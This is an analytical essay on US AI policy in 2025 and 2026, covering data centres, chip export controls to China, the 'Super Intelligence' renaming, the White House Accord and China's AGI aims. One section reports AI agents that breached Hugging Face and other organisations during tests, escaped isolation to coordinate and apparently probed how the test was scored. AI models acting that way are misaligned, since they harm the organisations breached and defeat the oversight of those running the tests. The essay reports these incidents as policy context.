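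Direct federal spending on AI computing is harder to add up, since agencies buy supercomputers and cloud services from many different budgets. One clear item is the $150 million that Congress gave the Energy Department for AI models in the budget law of July 2025, an amount the four companies would spend in under two hours. Even if the federal total were $10 billion a year, which is probably much too high, the companies would still be spending more than 70 times as much.

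The government is helping private AI projects by leasing land and speeding up permits, while companies choose what to build, own it and take most of the losses if it fails. This is nothing like a Manhattan Project for AI. Neither Biden nor Trump used the long-term contracts or priority ratings that the US-China commission had recommended for AGI.

The $33.3 billion from Japan, almost as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost, reached Ohio through a trade agreement that Trump's officials negotiated. They used the government's bargaining power to fund power stations without asking Congress for the money. The government therefore did more than clear the way, but OpenAI still controls the AI itself.

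### Did anyone need the race?

The need for power is real. The Energy Department warned in 2025 that data centres would take half of all new American electricity by 2030 and that supply would fall short. Companies can pay for power stations, but they need government approval to build them. Permits and power lines involve many agencies, states and landowners, most of whom have no particular reason to hurry. Competition with a foreign rival gives officials a reason to put data centres ahead of other work and gives communities a reason to accept them. A national security argument can also make a project eligible for federal help. Under Executive Order 14318, a data centre has to add more than 100 megawatts of demand to qualify, but a power line or chip factory of any size qualifies if it "protects national security".

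But that order is good evidence that federal support for data centres didn't need race language. It gave them their broadest federal help without mentioning China or a race, and almost everything in it would make sense as ordinary industrial policy. Trump's talk of winning appeared in the AI Action Plan and his speeches instead.

Companies used the argument to get things they already wanted. Stargate's backers had started building before they went to the White House, and OpenAI changed its emphasis to suit its audience. In March 2025 it told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. When it announced the Ohio lease 17 months later, it wrote about jobs, water, schools and free credits for students, and did not mention China or a race. It referred to keeping "our lead", but meant its own lead over other laboratories, which it has to defend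 against American as well as Chinese rivals.

This suggests that the data centre had a good enough business case without OpenAI's warnings about China. The warnings may still be sincere, since a company can fear China and also talk to its neighbours about water. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio will mostly use power equipment that AEP already has, so federal help with new power matters mainly for what comes later.

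The dates also fit poorly with a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner thought AGI probable by 2027, and Anthropic told the White House to expect something similar in late 2026 or 2027. Biden's deadline of December 2027 might just have been early enough. The first computers in Ohio will start running in 2028 at the earliest, and construction at Paducah will continue until 2031. If AGI arrives by 2027 and the first to build it wins for good, these sites will open after the race is over. They make much more sense if the country expects to sell AI for decades.

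## Do US decisions on chip exports fit a belief in a decisive race?

Decisions on selling chips to China are a better test of what the US government believes about AGI than its support for data centres at home. An official can support more data centres whether he expects AGI in two years or never. But if officials thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, they would be very unlikely to sell their main rival the chips it needs, because no profit or trade deal could make up for losing the race.

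A decision to sell chips to a rival is good evidence against a belief in a decisive race, but a refusal is much weaker evidence for one, because governments were refusing to sell useful technology to rivals long before anyone talked about AGI.

### Biden's controls on China

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Schneider and Zhang, 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*). The year before, Eric Schmidt's commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

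The administration had already restricted Nvidia's and AMD's sales of high-end AI chips to China, and those restrictions became public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. On 7 October the administration announced the full policy, which also restricted the tools, software and American expertise that Chinese companies needed to make such chips themselves.

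Someone can want the largest possible lead without believing in a finish line, so Sullivan's phrase need not refer to a race to AGI, even though it sounds as if it does. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy technology "force multipliers", meaning they strengthen many other industries. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, told Schneider and Zhang that the stated purpose was to hold back China's military. Older controls covered items with an identifiable military use, such as chips hardened against radiation. The new ones covered items several steps back in the supply chain, commercial chips that a country would also need to design modern weapons.

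The October controls fit a belief in a decisive race, but they also fit concern about hypersonic missiles. Some officials probably had both in mind, since Sullivan's planning exercise that year had considered AGI.

In October 2023 Biden's officials lowered the performance limit for chips sold to China, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within it. The officials also began to require licences for exports to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They feared that Chinese companies were renting chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies, according to Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 had to sell its holdings in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. That deal took months, and officials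 wanted a system that did not need a separate negotiation for each country.

### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule put every other country into one of three groups.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
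| Middle group | Most of the world, including India and many NATO members | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington |
| Adversaries | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Effectively none |

Two exemptions made the caps looser than they look. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the caps. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could also buy up to 320,000 chips over two years outside its country's cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

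American cloud companies could get a single permission to build around the world, but with limits on where they put their chips. A company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and close allies combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group.

Sullivan publicly stated the rule's purpose in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a press release from the Commerce Department's export control office. He said that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The office also put the first controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. According to Winter-Levy,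 no existing model had reached that threshold. Open models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a rival could download the better open model.

American export policy has come closest to a race to AGI when Biden's officials tried to decide where in the world anyone could train the best models. They limited chip exports to friendly countries as well as China. ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology, subtitled its emergency edition "Can Biden Secure the AGI?"

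But the fear of leaks to China explains much of the rule without reference to AGI. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, a guest on the podcast, said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. In the text of the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials justified the controls by warning that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. Neither the press release nor the White House fact sheet mentions AGI, and the fact sheet also includes the hope that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which fits the race for AI leadership.

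The caps were also rather high for a policy meant to keep AGI out of other countries. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can in theory do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 50,000 of them would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A country in the middle group could therefore have trained a model above the rule's threshold, though it would have struggled to keep up as frontier models grew.

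Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, arguing that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that Huawei did not seem to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and that China would have few such chips to export while it was still smuggling them in.

Trump's Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The department also promised to keep the technology from adversaries, and warned companies that same day about the risks of letting American chips train Chinese models. The withdrawal therefore reveals little about Trump's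 view of a race with China, but it fits the White House's aim of selling American AI to as many other countries as possible.

### Selling chips to China

In April 2025 Trump's officials required a licence even for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The officials let sales resume that summer. The H20 was weak enough that someone who believed in a decisive race could conceivably have accepted the decision to resume sales.

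The decision to allow H200 exports to China is much harder to explain by a belief in a decisive race. Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described it as "fully capable" of training modern AI systems.

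In January 2026, the Commerce Department set terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The department would judge export applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Sales could not reduce the supply for American customers, and China could get at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to customers in the United States. Each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

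These limits protected the American lead to some extent. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that the effective computing power behind the best model grows tenfold a year, so if H200s were the only chips that mattered, having twice as many as China would put America less than four months ahead. America's real margin was larger because its companies also had newer chips, which Trump refused to sell to China. Even so, a government that expected the winner to dominate for good would hardly give up part of its margin for a tariff.

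Very few chips reached China at first. By February 2026, Nvidia had a licence to sell a small number there but had earned no revenue from it. By May, the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered anything, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese companies had held off buying after guidance from their government.

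By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which relies on Reuters. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. The Hong Kong stock was twelve times the number of chips Biden's rule would normally have allowed India through 2027. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, covering the H200 and related chips.

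On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused deliveries before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). So by late 2026 China was getting few H200s, as a supporter of strict controls would want, but mostly because Beijing had chosen not to take them.

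The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department had finally acted to limit Chinese companies' use of rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department also required licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the diffusion rule, which it had never enforced.

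One good reason for the new rule is that Chinese companies can use foreign data centres to rent newer chips they can't legally buy, such as Nvidia's Blackwells. The rule closes that gap. It seems strange from a government that had approved the sale of thousands of H200s, but it moves American policy back toward what a race to AGI would require.

Trump's own comments that day point the other way. The Treasury secretary had complained that Commerce was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A president who thought these chips could decide who dominates the world would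 not easily accept a delay to protect a trade truce.

### Denying chips or selling them

Supporters of strict controls and supporters of chip sales to China disagree mostly about timing. Those who favor strict controls argue that China can't yet make enough good chips of its own, so a ban keeps it behind during the years that matter most.

David Sacks and Nvidia argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, their engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its research. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office, defended the H200 decision similarly, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

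In a hypothetical example with invented dates, a ban on US chip sales leaves China badly short of chips but leads Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2031 rather than 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028 and decides everything, the ban is clearly right, because Huawei catches up too late. If countries are still competing over AI in 2040, selling may be wiser, because the ban helped China's chip industry catch up five years sooner.

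The theory of dependence therefore assumes a long race for AI leadership. Its supporters could accept that AGI is possible, but not that it is both near and decisive. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also contrasts a sprint to AGI with a marathon to spread AI, and describes the sprint as the usual view in national security circles. Trump's chip sales suggest that this view didn't prevail in his White House, whereas denying chips would have been compatible with either view.

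Beijing's restrictions on chip imports are a problem for the theory that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, because the theory works only if China keeps buying. Supporters could reply that Beijing restricted imports because it feared that dependence on Nvidia would hold back its own chipmakers, as they had predicted. But China had been spending heavily on self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, eight years before Biden's controls, so sales probably would not have changed its plans much.

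### What Congress did about chips

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced AI chips before Nvidia could export them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act, with White House support, and Congress left it out of the bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Commerce Department's condition that H200 sales must not reduce American supply looks like a weaker version of the same idea. Neither measure would have satisfied someone who expected a decisive race, since China could still buy any chips left over.

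Congress moved closer to denial in 2026. By early December, the leaders who had to agree had cleared three bills for inclusion in the new defence package:

- The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's new bill, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
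- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after talks with allied governments.

None of the measures in the package was law yet, because both houses still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. The Overwatch Act would not ban H200 sales to China outright. Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China, so the act's main effect on direct sales would be to prevent him from allowing them later.

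Nvidia's troubles had also helped the bills, which makes their sudden progress weaker evidence of a new belief in AGI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, and returned 11 days later with Trump's help. Senators questioned him about export controls on the day of the last of the three approvals. The bills also had broad support. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from the left of her party, backed all three and had joined Chuck Schumer in September to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described.

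### Why safety advocates and China hawks agreed

The House China committee urged Biden's officials to go ahead with the diffusion rule. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, later jointly praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. Pottinger is a prominent China hawk, while Amodei had warned senators in 2023 that AI itself might become dangerous.

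Hawks want to keep chips from China's army and its surveillance agencies, and to keep America ahead economically. Many people in the AI safety community want a lead for Aschenbrenner's reason, so that American developers have time to slow down. Chips also matter to safety advocates as one of the few practical means of controlling who trains the largest models. (Anthropic competes with Chinese companies too, so it has a commercial reason to support the controls.)

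Hawks and safety advocates can agree on a ban on chip exports because it does not specify what America should do with its lead. If Beijing offered a verifiable agreement to limit the most dangerous AI research, some safety advocates might be willing to relax chip controls in return, while many hawks would see that as giving up America's best advantage. The Chip Security Act could serve both groups, because hawks want to track chips to catch smugglers, and inspectors checking an agreement with China would also need to know where the chips are.

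## How did "Super Intelligence" become official government language in 2026?

Trump's officials changed their attitude to American AI while they were also deciding which chips China could buy. In January 2026 they mostly wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster. By December they had stopped calling the technology AI and were agreeing with AI companies on dates for hiring safety auditors.

### From speed to early access

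Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the January position in the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He treated military AI as a race between armies to adopt models that companies already sell, so the race did not depend on anyone building AGI. He wanted the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than using systems that did not always behave as intended.

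That spring, Anthropic's Mythos gave officials a different worry because it is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Such a model helps defenders patch those weaknesses, but it helps attackers just as much if they get it first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) credits Mythos with shifting the administration's approach.

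Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. (Biden's 2023 order had relied on the amount of computing used in training.) Developers can then voluntarily let the government examine a covered model before release.

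An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of early access to new models. The administration abandoned it two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation, and the final order asks for up to 30 days. The companies had reason to want a shorter period. Emil Michael of the Pentagon estimated that America leads China by six to 12 months. If so, holding back every new model for 90 days could have used up between a quarter and a half of that lead, while 30 days would use up between a twelfth and a sixth. These are upper limits, because a company can finish its own tests while the government has the model.

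The cut may also be smaller than it looks. Under the order, the government's 30 days of access end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, although Defense One describes them as access before public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public.

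Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. An agency that wanted to require them would need authority from another law.

Trump gave both security and competitive reasons for the order. He wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and promised a cybersecurity effort that would strengthen both national security and "our global AI dominance". He did not mention AGI, China or a race. The two aims are compatible here, because a country becomes safer and more likely to stay ahead when it protects its networks and models from theft.

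The same month, he signed a counterpart for the classified sector, a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directed them to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure that their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Hegseth's strategy had put much less weight on control.

### The summer's break-ins and the calls to slow down

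In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Less than six weeks later, AI agents broke into a company although nobody had told them to.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

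These cases are closer to loss of control than to the crimes covered by the June order. No foreign government had stolen the agents, and no criminal was using them. The companies regained control, so the break-ins don't show that a permanent loss of control is imminent. But they made the danger much easier to explain to politicians.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, just after Jacob Coxon left the company with his warning about human extinction. Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported.

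A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind its competitors. But if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would pass it, and if both slowed down, a Chinese company might pass them. Amodei's other two steps therefore depended on agreement with rivals, and the last depended on governments.

Trump did not want to slow down. Within two days he answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. He also dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax, according to dpa-AFX's *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026).

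He was more willing to discuss those risks with Beijing. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. This is a modest form of the cooperation Amodei wanted, since an incident channel lets governments warn each other but doesn't limit what either builds. It is also compatible with a race, just as Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963.

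In the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "Super Intelligence", but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day.

### What happened on 29 September

By then Trump had been using the new name for at least several days. On 23 September, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in the company's own tests.

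The next day Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI's risks. Six of them signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

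The signatories promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the company's board to oversee all of this.

The first layer covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, which Biden's memorandum had already addressed. It also includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is plainly a response to the summer's break-ins, and the promise concerns control over the AI itself as well as over the people who use it.

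The Accord adopts part of Amodei's first step. He wanted evaluators to work inside the companies, but the Accord only lets an outside auditor visit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They will meet to set safety standards, but they did not promise to coordinate their pace. Although they must fix any problem they find, none of the four commitments makes them delay a model until they do.

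Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The text leaves open whether its steps should later become law. Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the idea of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

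A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed the order on terminology. He told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" and not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

### Does the new name claim that machines are smarter than people?

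Legally, Super Intelligence still means what the statute calls AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Since 29 September, a spam filter run by a federal agency has counted as Super Intelligence, because people give it the objective of catching junk mail and it predicts which messages are junk.

Trump came closest to a claim about AI's abilities in the order's opening section. He wrote that frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve they "increasingly represent" a new era. But he mostly described what people could do with better tools. AI, he wrote, will "amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans do things that were previously impossible. Older tools, such as the microscope, have done the same. He did not claim that any machine is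 smarter than a person, or that one soon will be.

The order also does not describe AI as a race to AGI. Trump did not give a date, name a rival or suggest that the first country to reach some level of AI would gain a lasting advantage. He wrote about American leadership, putting the country "at the forefront" of a technological revolution.

A new legal definition could change this. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had until 28 November to propose one that "reflects the capabilities" described in the opening section, and to assess whether it should replace the current definition of AI. No text was public by early December, but a proposal may exist, because he only had to give it to the president.

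If Kratsios keeps the current definition, "Super Intelligence" will still cover spam filters. If he limits it to the most capable systems, agencies will have no official word for the rest, because Trump has told them to stop using "AI". Congress would also have to decide which systems each of its many AI laws applies to. Trump could adopt a new definition for the executive branch, as long as it is consistent with existing law, but only Congress can change the one in the statute.

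The name "Super Intelligence" makes official documents harder to interpret. Biden's memorandum and the first half of Trump's AI Action Plan never used the word "superintelligence", which was informative because both could have used it. After 29 September, the term "super intelligence" in a federal report shows only that the report follows the order. This may cause the most difficulty for the Pentagon's committee on AGI when it reports to Congress. If its members want to warn that machines could overtake people, they will have to explain that they don't mean the Super Intelligence that the Pentagon already uses.

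### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

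Trump wrote that the Force's job is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The Force will also deal with consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Winning a race would hardly require dealing with religious organisations, so Trump seems to have wanted the Force to calm the public as well.

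Clayton has argued for speed by saying that "the risk of not being first is high." This could mean that the first country with AGI would dominate permanently, or that the United States could lose export markets or a military edge for a few years. Trump's announcement favours the milder reading, since he asked the Force to keep America in the lead but didn't define a point at which the race would be won.

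Most of what the Force has visibly done since then is about safety. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the Accord and agreed the following dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will put controls in place |
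| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The dates make the Accord more concrete than it was in September, but the auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies do the same for their financial accounts, and it works tolerably well there because the law sets the rules and punishes fraud. The Accord has no such rules or penalties.

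At the same meeting, the officials and companies discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". This topic also concerned security and had little to do with beating China to AGI.

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The 13 October memorandum creating it starts with Trump's wish that America lead the world in AI, then turns to criminals, fraudsters and foreign governments that might misuse the technology. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force also takes over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which Trump had ordered created to sue states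 over their AI laws. The same officials will therefore pursue people who misuse AI and coordinate lawsuits against states that try to regulate it.

Here the goals of winning the race and making AI safe start to conflict. Stopping spies from stealing a model serves both goals. A state law that made developers test their models for longer might make the models safer, but it would also slow the developers down, and the administration has usually put speed first in such cases. The Force has not yet had to choose between speed and safety in public. It will have to if an auditor finds in 2027 that a company's best model cannot be kept under control and the company wants to release it anyway.

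### Strategy or branding?

Trump's explanation for the new name is mostly that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", he told reporters, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Yeni Safak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government* reports that his aides gave a different reason, which was to recognise the technology's "immense opportunity" and American leadership in it.

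The name also had a political purpose. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that Trump first suggested it to calm the fears that AI leaders had raised. In a Quinnipiac University poll from around the time of the order, 71 percent of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Even choosing a more attractive name is arguably a strategy. American companies can't build the power stations and data centres they need if three quarters of their neighbours object, so an administration that wants to stay ahead of China has to care what the public thinks. On this view, the name could also help reduce opposition, like the pledge to keep data centres from raising electricity bills.

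But "Super Intelligence" is a strange name for calming people, since superintelligence is what Coxon and others fear. It doesn't seem to have helped by November, since voters made AI's poor reputation clear in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

The June order is better evidence for the branding view. Four months before the name change, Trump was already combining dominance with security, asking companies for voluntary cooperation and refusing to license models, and he called the technology AI throughout. The Accord and the Force extend that policy and could have done so under the old name. Trump had also tried to rename the Pentagon in September 2025, when he told officials to call it the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name.

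Since September he has put considerable effort into promoting the new term. In October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" On 28 November, the day Kratsios's definition was due, he complained that Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and claimed that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory.

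Atkins could try to get companies to switch terms. The SEC, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, can publish guidance or question companies about the words in their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process, including a study of what switching would cost companies. Companies could also sue, arguing that the First Amendment forbids the government from forcing them to use particular words. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained what Atkins was planning.

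Critics mostly treated the claim as a question of free speech. Billy Binion of the libertarian magazine Reason compared it to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would disregard anything said by anyone who endorsed the term. These criticisms don't address the Accord or the Force, and it would be a mistake to dismiss either because the name is silly.

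Companies also have to decide whether to use the term. At one White House event, Musk said "AI" and then corrected himself to "SI". Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) points out that technology companies still want federal contracts from Trump, but that the new Democratic majorities in Congress may soon investigate how closely they worked with him.

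## Is China racing to AGI, and would the first to reach it win decisively?

The argument for a race to AGI rests on two factual claims: that China is trying to build AGI first, and that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive advantage. If China isn't racing, the United States has more time to be careful. If the winner's lead would be temporary, the United States could recover from losing.

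### What Beijing has said and done

AI Plus, China's main AI policy, is a plan to spread AI through the economy. Its most urgent aims are to raise growth and cope with demographic problems, and its text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI but promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

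China's official statements about AGI are ambiguous because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. The Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's top leaders, used the term when it called for developing the technology in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025, has someone who believes China is racing to AGI argue with a sceptic about what the leaders meant. The sceptic points out that the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. The industry ministry then listed AGI beside the metaverse in a funding round for projects that planned data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

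The believer cites Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. In February 2025, Gao wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, which he called the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government, but warned that this could change.

Other specialists are more concerned. In the CSET interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang speak of China's "quest" for AGI and list the Chinese term first among the things people misunderstand about it.

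China has also made proposals on AI safety, but these are weak evidence of its aims, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke see a strong appetite for cooperation. They point to a new association that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and to a plan for global AI governance that Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. The licensing rules are better evidence of China's aims because they delay its own companies. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 and had to wait months for permission to offer it to the public.

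### What Chinese companies want, and what they can afford

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. "Our destination is AGI", said Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made a commercial case for it, arguing that because wages make up about half of world output, a machine that does most human work would create the world's largest industry. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful and said nobody yet knew how to build AGI.

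Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. But American politicians usually mean the Chinese state when they say "China", and a company founder's ambition doesn't show that the state has the same goal.

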